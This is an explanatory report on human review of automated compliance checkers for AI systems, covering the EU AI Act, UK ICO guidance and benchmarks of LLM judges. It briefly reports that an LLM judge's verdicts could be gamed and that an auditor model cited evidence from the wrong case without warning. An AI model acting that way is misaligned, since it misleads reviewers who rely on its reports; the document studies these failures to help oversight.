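# Human review of automated compliance findings about AI systems

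## Automated compliance checks and the job of the human reviewer

In an automated compliance check, software judges whether an AI system, a document describing one, or an ordinary company report meets a rule, which may come from a law, a technical standard or a company's internal policy. Lawyers, auditors and compliance officers have long done these checks by hand. Companies and researchers now give much of the first reading to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and a human expert then confirms, changes or rejects the result. We call the software the checker and the expert the reviewer.

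Cost explains a good part of the interest in automated compliance checks. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that assessing a single AI system under the European Union's AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500, a burden that falls hardest on small firms. An automated checker can read the documentation for such an assessment in minutes, but it makes mistakes, and a person who reads only its report will miss some of them.

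### From Article 12 to a reviewed finding

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and Article 12 requires those systems to keep logs. Suppose a company sells such a ranking tool and has written the technical documentation the Act requires. It wants to know whether that documentation shows compliance with Article 12.

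Someone first has to split the article into requirements, single duties that a person or a program can test separately. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text, has three paragraphs. The first requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically, and to be able to do so over its whole lifetime, which makes two requirements. The second adds four more: the logs must help to identify situations in which the system may become a risk, help to identify situations in which it may undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and allow the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to monitor its operation. The third sets four minimum contents for the logs, such as the start and end time of each use, but only for remote biometric identification. On this reading, the ranking tool faces six requirements and a face-recognition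 system ten. A checker that overlooks the condition in the third paragraph will wrongly report four breaches for the ranking tool.

Splitting a law therefore already requires interpretation. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) compares it to requirements engineering, which turns a client's wishes into software specifications, because someone must interpret an abstract duty, assign it to a responsible actor and translate it into technical or organisational controls.

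The software then looks for evidence. In a common design, it splits the documentation into passages, ranks them by similarity to the requirement and gives the top few to a language model. Marino and colleagues skip this step in their tests and give the model a short excerpt in full, along with the article. What counts as evidence is partly an engineering question. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for developers, matches common tools to the purposes in Article 12. An inference log, which records each use of the model and its circumstances, serves all of these purposes. Drift detection, which shows whether incoming data has moved away from the training data, serves monitoring after sale. Data version records let an engineer trace unwanted behaviour to the dataset that caused it.

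For each requirement, the checker returns a finding, which consists of a verdict (fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled) and the evidence and reasons for it. Suppose the company's documentation describes a log that stores every ranking with its time and model version, and deletes entries after 90 days. On the lifetime requirement in Article 12, the checker returns "not fulfilled" and quotes the sentence about 90 days. The reviewer reads the passage and disagrees, because Article 12 concerns whether the system can keep recording throughout its lifetime. Article 19 covers how long the company keeps each record, and generally sets a minimum of six months. The reviewer changes the verdict to "fulfilled" and opens a new finding under Article 19, which the company probably does not meet.

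The checker again returns "not fulfilled" for monitoring after sale, because it found no mention of drift detection. The reviewer suspects that the company described it in an annex, and finds it there. The earlier error came from misreading the law, while this one arose because the model never received the right page. The checker's stated reasons would have helped the reviewer catch the first error but not the second, where the reasoning was sound given the passages the model had received. Both corrections, with the reviewer's name, the time and the reasons, go into an audit trail, a lasting record of each finding and the reviewer's response to it.

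Many products on the market do much less than this. Tao and colleagues examined 12 public AI Act checkers, of which eight are questionnaires, two are conversational assistants and two are technical analysis tools. Only the conversational assistants use AI. The questionnaires' only evidence is the user's own description of the system.

### Two things to check, and why the right answer is often missing

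The documentation in this example could describe a flawless log even if an engineer switched the log off last month. A finding based on a document supports a conclusion about the system only as far as the document's description is true. Assessors still rely heavily on documentation. The compliance experts Marino and colleagues interviewed confirmed earlier research that ranked it as the most important input, ahead of material such as source code and staff interviews.

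Other automated checks examine the system's own output, such as a chatbot's answers, summaries, or rankings of applicants. These checks often use an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade or classify text, including text from other models. The judge might check that a customer-service bot never promises a refund outside company policy. Some tools use test results instead. COMPL-AI, one of the analysis tools in Tao and colleagues' sample, maps principles of the AI Act to a model's benchmark scores.

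Measuring a checker's accuracy means comparing its verdicts with the ground truth, the correct verdict for each item. For documents, the correct verdict is hard to establish, mainly because the law is unsettled. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and nobody has yet settled what that means for a tool that ranks job applicants. Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Because those duties do not apply yet, there are also no enforcement decisions under Article 12 to consult.

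Researchers use expert labels, the verdicts of qualified people, in place of a ground truth, but experts disagree. Marino and colleagues had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, because companies publish almost no real documentation of this kind. Three people with legal training, from a team of six, then rated each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. In the worst case, an excerpt about a credit-scoring system, rated against the article on risk management, received ratings of 1, 5 and 5.

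Some of the disagreement reflected the raters' temperaments more than the law. One rater habitually scored well below the others and another well above, and agreement rises to 0.786 without those two. The study reasonably kept them and used the median of the three ratings as its reference. But if the experts rate an excerpt 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5, and a checker that rates it 1 counts as badly wrong, even though it may have detected the same flaw as the strict expert.

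Volume is the main difficulty in reviewing outputs. If a chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a day and each takes two minutes to read, one day's conversations would take a person over 400 working days to read. Experts can label only a few hundred conversations. They also disagree about vague wording in the policy, as they do about vague wording in a statute.

### Counting a checker's errors

The usual measures of a checker are easiest to follow in an invented example where the truth is known. In this one, 100 of 1,000 items breach a requirement, so the prevalence (the share of items that are real breaches) is 10%. A flag is a verdict that an item breaches the requirement, and a pass is a verdict that it complies. The checker flags 90% of the real breaches (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the compliant items (its specificity).

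| | Flags | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breaches | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Compliant items | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 flags are false alarms, so the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only 50%. The checker is right nine times out of ten on both breaches and compliant items, but there are nine times as many compliant items. Precision depends on how common breaches are, even when the checker stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were breaches, the checker would catch nine of them and raise 99 false alarms, so one flag in twelve would be real. If 500 were breaches, precision would rise to 90%, but one in ten of the items it passed would be a breach. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's precision figure if it was measured on documents with a different share of breaches from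 the buyer's own.

The reviewer does the least work by reading only the flagged items, which in the example cuts the reading from 1,000 items to 180. This also removes the false alarms if the reviewer judges every flag correctly, but people judge less reliably once they have seen a machine's answer (automation bias). The reviewer never sees the ten misses among the 820 passes and can't tell how many there are. The file would show the same 180 flags, 90 of them confirmed, if the passes hid 200 breaches instead of ten, although the checker's sensitivity would then be 31% instead of 90%. Reading a few passes as well may not reveal the misses, since a random sample of 50 would contain none of the ten slightly more than half the time.

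Plain agreement with the truth is also a poor summary. The checker in the table is right on 900 of 1,000 items, but a program that passes everything would be too, because only 100 items are breaches. Kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for agreement expected by chance. The checker flags 18% of items and 10% are breaches, so its results would match the truth by chance on 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.756 of the items. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which gives (0.900 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or about 0.59, for the checker and 0 for the program that passes everything.

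When verdicts lie on a scale, as in the study by Marino and colleagues, researchers often use a weighted kappa. Quadratic weighting counts a two-point gap four times as heavily as a one-point gap, so a checker that is often slightly off can still score well. Weighted or not, kappa measures agreement with a chosen reference, so a high kappa against a panel of experts means that the checker's verdicts resemble the panel's.

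### What the AI Act requires, and from when

Four articles of the Act matter most for this kind of work. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities and outside assessors what they need to judge it. Recital 71, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, its training, testing and validation, and its risk management, and says the provider should keep the documentation up to date. Under the 2026 amendments, smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 12 requires that logs be kept.

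Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, which includes understanding the system's limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to override its output. The person overseeing the ranking tool is the recruiter who looks at the ranked applicants. Article 14 does not regulate the work of the expert who checks the tool's documentation. It also does not oblige a company to have a person review the findings of software that reads technical documentation, because such software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 14's provisions may still be a sensible model for anyone who designs that review.

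Article 43 covers conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must undergo before it goes on the market. The Act defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the high-risk requirements, which include Articles 11, 12 and 14 (the definition appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*). For most uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers carry out the assessment themselves. Within that annex, outside bodies are currently involved only for biometric systems, according to the European Union's amending regulation. AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices, follows that law's procedure. So the reviewer of the ranking tool's documentation will usually work for the company whose product is under review, or receive fees from it.

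The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed Articles 11, 12 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Companies that run checkers against Article 12 today are therefore preparing for a duty that does not yet bind them. Article 43 is in a section of the Act that the postponement does not name, so it formally keeps the general date, but there is little to assess under it until the requirements it tests apply. Systems already on the market before the new dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

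### What the UK regulator counts as meaningful review

British data protection law comes closer to specifying what a reviewer must do, though for another kind of decision. It places conditions on "solely automated" decisions that significantly affect a person, such as the refusal of credit. A decision does not count as solely automated if a human had meaningful involvement in it. The current provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, then had to explain what "meaningful" means.

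The ICO's draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for human involvement. The human should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. They should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The criteria apply to every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of how the human took part. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. A manager who looks at the clocking-in records before issuing a warning for lateness meets the standard.

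Ad hoc spot-checks do not meet the ICO's test for meaningful human involvement, because some decisions then go out with no human check. A reviewer who opens only the 180 flagged results out of 1,000 would have no meaningful involvement in the other 820. But the test covers significant decisions about people, and a finding about a company's technical documentation is not one, so a compliance team can still choose which findings to read.

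The criteria are not final. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May, and on 13 November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Under the existing rules, organisations seem to implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, according to evidence reported in the ICO's (2026) draft impact assessment for the guidance.

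The ICO's *Human review*, part of its toolkit for AI audits, gives more concrete guidance on the daily running of a review. The ICO expects reviewers to have a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. The organisation should log each time a reviewer overrides the system and why, and should decide in advance how to sample results for testing and what error rate to tolerate. The toolkit also suggests an exercise modelled on mystery shopping, in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

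## Tests of automated checkers against the law and expert judgement

To build AIReg-Bench, Marino and colleagues planted flaws in fictional technical documentation, then compared how language models and legal experts scored each text. The test is roughly a software version of the ICO's mystery-shopping exercise for human reviewers, and it is probably the closest published test to what an AI Act checker does.

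### How closely language models match legal experts

A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the documentation in stages. It first invented systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. It then received one of five articles of the Act (on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security) and devised subtle ways for the system to breach it. Finally, it wrote an excerpt that showed the breach without pointing it out. Marino and colleagues steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance instead. The reference answer is the experts' median score rather than the planted flaw, presumably because the model could describe the flaw badly or create another by accident. The experts never saw the plan. They mostly found the excerpts realistic, with a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5.

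The experts' agreement of 0.651 is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that works for any number of raters. It is calculated by dividing the disagreement among scores for the same excerpt by the disagreement expected if all 360 scores were shuffled at random among the excerpts, then subtracting the result from 1. At 0.651, the experts disagreed about 35% as much as they would have by chance. They disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

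Ten models then scored the same excerpts under nearly the same instructions. The experts could look things up, while the models had only the excerpt, a description of the system and the text of the article. The table compares each model with the median expert.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score | More lenient | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
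| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

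Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts and was more than one point off on only seven of the 120 excerpts. For a reviewer, the last two columns matter at least as much as kappa, because a checker that is too strict takes up some of the reviewer's time, while one that is too lenient adds to the problems that are missed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have nearly the same kappa, but GPT-4o was more lenient than the experts about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4. The model that was too lenient most often was o3 mini, on more than half of the excerpts, and it was too strict on two.

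When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh, its average excess over the experts' scores fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722. The instruction seems to have lowered scores largely regardless of whether they were too high. Withholding the text of the article reduced kappa more, to 0.654, so a checker should probably be given the text of the law even if its model saw the Act in training.

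The excerpts are easier to check than real documentation in one important way. The generator had instructions to avoid breaches that consist of a lie or a missing detail, so the texts tend to state their breaches openly. In one of them, the fictional provider of a traffic-hazard system reports that less than 12% of its incident data comes from outlying districts with about 35% of the road network, and that the system underrates the danger there. A real provider might well leave that paragraph out, and AIReg-Bench does not test whether a model would notice the omission.

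### What agreement with a median expert proves

The three experts scored the traffic excerpt 2, 3 and 3, and all of them wrote that the data was unrepresentative and the provider's remedies fell short. The expert who gave a 2 would have scored it lower if Article 10 had clearer limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3, the experts' median, on similar grounds. In this case, agreement with the median means that the model found the same problem as the experts and judged it about as serious.

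The credit-scoring excerpt with scores of 1, 5 and 5 is harder to interpret. The strict expert may have noticed a real problem that the other two overlooked, such as a risk management process that stopped at launch when Article 9 requires it throughout a system's life. The strict expert may also have misread the excerpt, or the article may support both readings until a court chooses between them. The experts scored independently, and taking the median meant that no one had to find out who was right. The median is 5 in all three cases, so a model that answers 5 gets full marks even if it has missed a breach.

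Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 are not directly comparable. The first figure measures agreement with a median, which smooths out individual quirks, while the second measures agreement among individuals, so the gap does not show that the model is more reliable than the experts. Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on 60 items, leaving out one expert at a time and testing whether the model or that expert came closer to the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none. On these texts, the best model was an adequate substitute for any one member of the panel, though it could still miss the same things the panel missed.

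Errors in the expert labels also limit how precisely anyone can state a checker's accuracy. Suppose the experts' yes-or-no verdict is wrong on 10% of items, and a checker agrees with the experts on 90%. The checker may be right every time, with all the disagreements falling on the experts' mistakes. Or it may repeat all of those mistakes and add as many of its own, in which case it is right only 80% of the time. The test result is the same in both cases, and a larger sample would not distinguish them.

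Experts can disagree even about which part of the Act applies. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes a tool that reads a system's documentation and derives the requirements the system must meet. Five experts checked its output for two open-source systems. All five agreed with the tool that the first, a hiring system, was high-risk. For the second, an image-segmentation system, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell. Two experts commented that the documentation alone did not support applying the biometric categorisation rule that determined the classification, so at least part of the disagreement came from missing facts.

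A low alpha can mean that experts disagree widely, or that the items gave them little to disagree about, and a buyer needs the raw answers to tell which. The same study has an example of the second case. The experts judged 15 facts that the tool had extracted, and 62 of their 72 answers (86%) were "yes, correct". Alpha was still −0.03, because the experts differed on the same fact about as often as two answers picked at random would, which was about a quarter of the time. They approved of the tool's work in general, but their few objections did not fall on the same facts.

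### Newer models and questions about the Act

The ten models in AIReg-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors seem to have no published scores. The best recent evidence comes from an easier task, answering questions about the Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports on a challenge run by the German company regenold, with 110 questions that experts wrote or edited. Each question has up to five criteria that a correct answer must satisfy, and an LLM judge checks each answer against them.

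GPT-5.5, with a basic search tool that supplied five passages per question, met 95% of the criteria and answered 89% of the questions completely. Five developers entered assistants built for this kind of work. Two of these assistants ranked above GPT-5.5 overall, although their answers were correct about as often as GPT-5.5's. They ranked higher mainly because their answers were brief and cited the right paragraph without many irrelevant ones. The weakest entrant answered only 63% of the questions completely. The organisers had approached about 50 companies, laboratories and individuals, so the five entrants may well be better than the market as a whole.

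Some of the remaining errors may in fact be correct answers. The most frequently failed question asks whether a system that only structures or deduplicates information for a use in Annex III is high-risk. An answer had to give a clear "no" to pass, and the judge failed 45 of 48 answers, typically because the assistant had said "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the question-writer's preference. "Not necessarily" is arguably the correct answer, because under Article 6 an Annex III system is high-risk whenever it profiles people, however minor its task.

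A human reviewer examined 50 of the LLM judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. About half were chosen because the judge had failed an answer or given different results on repeated runs. In two cases the judge's results had varied between runs, and with less luck in the sampling the reviewer would have agreed with only 48. The result is encouraging for judges that apply short, specific criteria, but it also means that the judge followed the doubtful criterion about deduplication. The judge's accuracy depends on its criteria, and a reviewer who checks only whether it followed them will not discover that one of them is wrong.

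None of this tests a checker on a system's documentation. A model that can explain Article 12 perfectly still has to find the right page and decide whether the logs described there meet the article's requirements.

### The checkers that companies can use today

A small company that searches the web for an AI Act checker will probably find something much simpler than GPT-5.5. Tao and colleagues found 45 tools in September 2025 and kept the 12 that were public, reasonably popular and up to date with the final law. The most visited had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Only two of the 12 use AI, so the study provides evidence mostly about questionnaires and little about how well language models judge compliance.

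Tao and colleagues wrote six scenarios, one for each main branch of the Act:

- emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits
- software that screens CVs, which is high-risk
- a shop's chatbot, which has transparency duties
- a provider of a general-purpose model
- an email spam filter, which carries minimal risk
- a model used only for research, which falls outside the Act

They ran all six tools on the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. The average report length ranged from 46 words for one tool to over 1,000 for another.

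The tools are much better at classifying a system than at checking it. Ten of the 12 cover prohibited practices and the definition of high-risk systems, but only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of the duties for high-risk systems. Four cover Article 12, on logs. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers cover none of these seven articles. The maker of the applicant-ranking tool would learn from them that its product is high-risk, but little about whether its logs, data or human oversight are adequate.

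The advice is also vague. In the average report, 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may", against roughly 13% to 23% in collections of scientific text. Some hedging is proper, since the answer can depend on facts that the tool does not have, but Tao and colleagues say the reports often fail to separate missing facts from conditions in the law itself. They also found that 168 of the 220 sentences containing words such as "must" or "should" did not give the user a step to carry out. That standard is strict, and if a plainly stated duty counts as useful guidance, the share of unhelpful sentences drops from 76% to 15%. The reports fairly often state a duty without explaining how to meet it.

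Some of the 12 tools gave wrong results. One questionnaire treats any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the ban applies to its use for law enforcement in public places. None of the tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion. Given the same prompt, one of the two conversational tools classified a system as prohibited when the tool ran on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. Anyone who keeps such a finding as evidence should therefore record which model produced it.

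Tao and colleagues warn that these tools may foster a false sense of compliance. A company that receives a report with no warnings about data or security may assume it is ready and never build the missing safeguards. This is a sensible inference from the reports, but the study did not follow any users. Tao and colleagues also give no accuracy rate, because they did not try to establish the correct legal answer for every output. That answer would depend on details of the system that a short scenario leaves open.

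### Checking a statement rule by rule

Modern slavery law gives researchers a large public supply of real company documents, which the AI Act does not yet do. Australia requires companies to publish statements on how they assess and address slavery risks in their supply chains. In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) used 5,731 of these statements, with expert labels for individual sentences, to train a checker called CALLM.

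The checker, CALLM, reads a sentence in context and decides whether it satisfies one of nine criteria, such as approval by the company's governing body or a description of how the company remedies cases of slavery. Domain experts broke each criterion down into a few written rules. The rules on remedies, for example, distinguish action on actual cases from measures that only reduce risk. CALLM goes through the rules in writing before it answers yes or no, so a reviewer can check each step.

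During training, the model, which is small by current standards, writes several answers about the same sentence, and each answer receives four rewards. Two concern the format, and a third depends on whether the answer matches the expert label. For the fourth, an LLM judge reads the rules and grades the reasoning between 0 and 1, based on criteria such as whether it covers every relevant rule and whether it contradicts itself. This grade is needed because a correct yes or no can come from bad reasoning, which a reward based only on the label would reinforce. Training then makes the answers that scored above the rest of their group more likely.

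Xu and colleagues report results as F1, a single score that combines precision (P) and sensitivity (S) as 2PS / (P + S) and is high only if both are high. In their study, precision and sensitivity measure how well the checker finds sentences that satisfy a criterion, not how well it finds breaches. The invented checker in the first section, with a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 90% for breaches, would have an F1 of 0.64. CALLM's macro-F1, the plain average of its F1 scores for the nine criteria, was 0.639.

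This was the best result in the study, ahead of GPT-4o with a few worked examples (0.617) and the same small model trained without the judge (0.559). The second comparison is more informative because it isolates the judge's contribution. The lead over GPT-4o was small and uneven. CALLM had the highest score on only four of the nine criteria, and it scored only 0.439 on the effectiveness of a company's measures. A checker at this level can help a reviewer find relevant sentences, but the reviewer still needs to check each verdict.

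Xu and colleagues also had five volunteers, two of whom knew the field, compare answers by CALLM and GPT-4o for 54 sentences without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred CALLM's answer in 200 of 270 votes (74.1%). The volunteers judged by largely the same standards as the LLM judge, such as clarity and fidelity to the rules, so the study mostly confirms that the training achieved its aim. Five people are too few to tell how compliance professionals in general would vote.

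One of CALLM's printed mistakes shows that a rule-by-rule answer can be persuasive even when it is marked wrong. A bus company wrote that the boards of the three companies covered by its statement had approved it. CALLM worked through the approval rule in numbered steps and answered yes, but the expert label was no. According to the LLM judge's explanation, the reasoning had skipped the conditions for joint statements. A reviewer following the steps would have found each one plausible, and could have caught the error only by knowing which rule was missing. A lawyer might also dispute the label, since boards are normally the governing bodies the rule refers to.

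### Broad principles and the meaning of a confidence score

Rules of this kind name something to look for, but other laws state a principle and leave its application to judgement. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and its Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how well an LLM judge applies these two principles to cryptoasset promotions.

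On ordinary promotions, the judge was right 96% of the time about the first principle and 74% of the time about the Consumer Duty. The second figure is uncertain because there were only about 40 promotions per principle, and Sarkar's 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 87%. A language model wrote each promotion to be either compliant or non-compliant, and the judge was scored against that intended label. No regulator or independent expert confirmed the labels, and the same model wrote and judged the promotions.

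Most of the judge's errors on the Consumer Duty seem to be non-compliant promotions that it passed. Sarkar reports an F1 of 0.80 and an accuracy of 74%. If about half of the promotions were compliant, as seems to be the case, these figures imply that the judge passed nearly all the compliant promotions and about half of the non-compliant ones. Yet given one compliant and one non-compliant promotion, it scored the compliant one higher 98% of the time, so the main problem was that its threshold for passing was too low. A reviewer who worked upwards from the lowest score would have found the non-compliant promotions much faster than one who relied on the verdicts.

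Many checkers attach a confidence score to each verdict. Calibration error measures how far these scores differ from the actual rates of compliance. Suppose a checker scores 100 promotions. It gives 60 of them a 95% probability of compliance, but only 42 (70%) comply, a gap of 25 points. It gives the other 40 a 5% probability, and 10 (25%) comply, a gap of 20 points. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size: 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23.

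Sarkar's judge was about this far off, with a calibration error of 0.22 to 0.27, because it gave extreme scores too often. Sarkar used 20 promotions with known labels to fit a curve that converts the judge's raw scores into realistic probabilities. Applying the curve to the remaining promotions reduced the error to between 0.04 and 0.10. In the invented example, such a curve would turn 95% into about 70% and 5% into about 25%. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, and it needs labelled items that resemble the ones the checker will assess later. A company that skips this step should not use a rule such as "no review above 90% confidence" to decide what its reviewers read.

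Sarkar also found that some of the judge's verdicts could be gamed. Accuracy on ordinary texts is therefore a poor guide to the judge's reliability when a document's writer benefits from a pass.

### Real files and the people who review them

Financial auditing gives some evidence of how automated checkers perform on real documents. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired passages from 329 audited annual financial statements with paragraphs of the international accounting standards. Three language models judged 20,000 pairs as complied, not complied or not applicable. The models disagreed on 44% of the pairs, which human analysts then labelled. On these disputed pairs, the best single model had an F1 of about 71%, with each verdict weighted by how often it occurs.

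The human labels are not fully reliable either. Akasukpe and colleagues had two or three junior analysts label 163 of the disputed pairs. On the 161 pairs that all three labelled, any two analysts agreed 66% of the time on average (kappa 0.39). Senior specialists settled the disagreements in this sample, but nearly all of the other 8,700 or so disputed pairs carry the label of a single junior analyst. Analysts would probably agree more often on those pairs, because the sample includes the ones on which the three models gave three different answers. Even so, a second analyst would probably have agreed with the best model on some of its apparent errors.

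A verdict in this test also covers only one passage. "Not complied" means that the passage alone does not satisfy the requirement. A reviewer has to judge the whole file, because another page may satisfy it, as in the first section's example, where the description of drift detection was in an annex.

Unlike financial statements, technical documentation under the AI Act is mostly confidential, and none of these studies tested a checker on a company's internal compliance files. Those files are likely to be longer and messier than a generated excerpt, and their authors have reasons to present the system favourably, so a good score on AIReg-Bench may not carry over to them. A company can find out only by having its experts label some of its own files. It can then use even a small labelled sample to correct statistically for the checker's errors.

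None of the tests gave experts a checker's findings, let them confirm or change the verdicts, and then counted the remaining errors. The CALLM study came closest, but its volunteers only chose between two outputs. A person can rightly prefer the clearer of two explanations and still accept its wrong verdict.

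## Experiments on how automated checkers use evidence

A checker can reach the right verdict but cite evidence unrelated to it. Tests against expert labels do not reveal this because they score only the verdict. Reviewers, however, read the cited evidence to decide whether to accept the verdict. Researchers can test whether the verdict depends on the evidence by keeping the case the same, changing only the evidence that the checker receives, and seeing whether the verdict changes as expected.

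### Reports that cite evidence from the wrong case

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, ran this kind of experiment on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, including the EU AI Act and China's rules on recommendation algorithms. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor and wrote reports that named the issues, the actors and their duties, and cited evidence for its points. For each passage, Yoo varied the evidence in ten ways and kept the instructions and the auditor the same, which produced 600 reports.

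The surface evidence was up to five sentences from the passage, chosen for having the most words such as "risk" or "monitoring". The internal evidence described what happened inside a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the passage. One tool listed concepts that seemed to be active in the model, with readable labels such as "transparency", and another listed the words that its intermediate layers pointed towards. Many researchers want auditors to have this kind of access to a model's internals. In this experiment, though, even the right internal evidence could probably add little, because the question was what the passage requires and the auditor already had the passage.

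The auditor received the passage alone, with the surface evidence, with the output of a single internal tool (in five versions), with all the internal evidence, or with both kinds of evidence. In the tenth condition, all the internal evidence came from a different passage, and the auditor was not told. Five people wrote a model answer for each passage before seeing any reports, then scored the reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

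| Evidence given with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with internal evidence from the right case cited 10.13 entries on average, and those with internal evidence from the wrong case cited 9.65. Reports with surface evidence cited 3.87, although they beat the wrong-case reports on every score. A reviewer who judged quality by the number of citations would therefore have preferred the wrong-case reports to the better surface-evidence ones. The auditor seems to have cited whatever was easy to read, since it used 93% of the available concept labels when they came from the right case and 96% when they came from the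 wrong one.

An automatic check of the citations would not have helped either. Yoo's software confirmed that every cited entry existed in the material supplied to the auditor, but a wrong-case report can pass that check, so someone has to open the entry and compare it with the claim.

Of the 60 wrong-case reports, 39 were largely correct (a score of 4) but misused evidence badly. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. One report summarised the AI Act's requirements for technical documentation and logs mostly correctly, because the auditor could still read the passage, but supported the summary with entries from another case. The wrong evidence also made some of the content less accurate. In a report on the exceptions to high-risk status, the auditor missed part of the rule about systems that profile people.

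The figure of 39 is uncertain because it depends on where the raters drew the line between 3 and 4 for correctness. Another 20 wrong-case reports scored 3, and two raters who scored a subset of 20 cases had a weighted kappa of only 0.25 for correctness. They agreed much more about misuse (0.88). The concept labels were also so broad that an entry from the wrong case often looked much like one from the right case, which may explain part of the similarity in citation counts.

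Giving the auditor both kinds of evidence produced the most useful reports, but Yoo can't say why, because the combined package was also much larger, averaging about 23 entries compared with about three in the surface package. The combined package also led to more misuse than surface evidence alone in all 60 cases. The safer conclusion is that checkers should always see the source passage, whatever else they receive.

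LLM judges sometimes withhold a definite verdict when their evidence is irrelevant. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges 300 factual claims with evidence from professional fact-checkers, mixed with passages written for other claims. They then removed the real evidence and left only the other passages. The smallest judge reached a definite verdict on 203 claims with the real evidence and on 43 without it. For a larger model from the same family, the number fell from 146 to 21.

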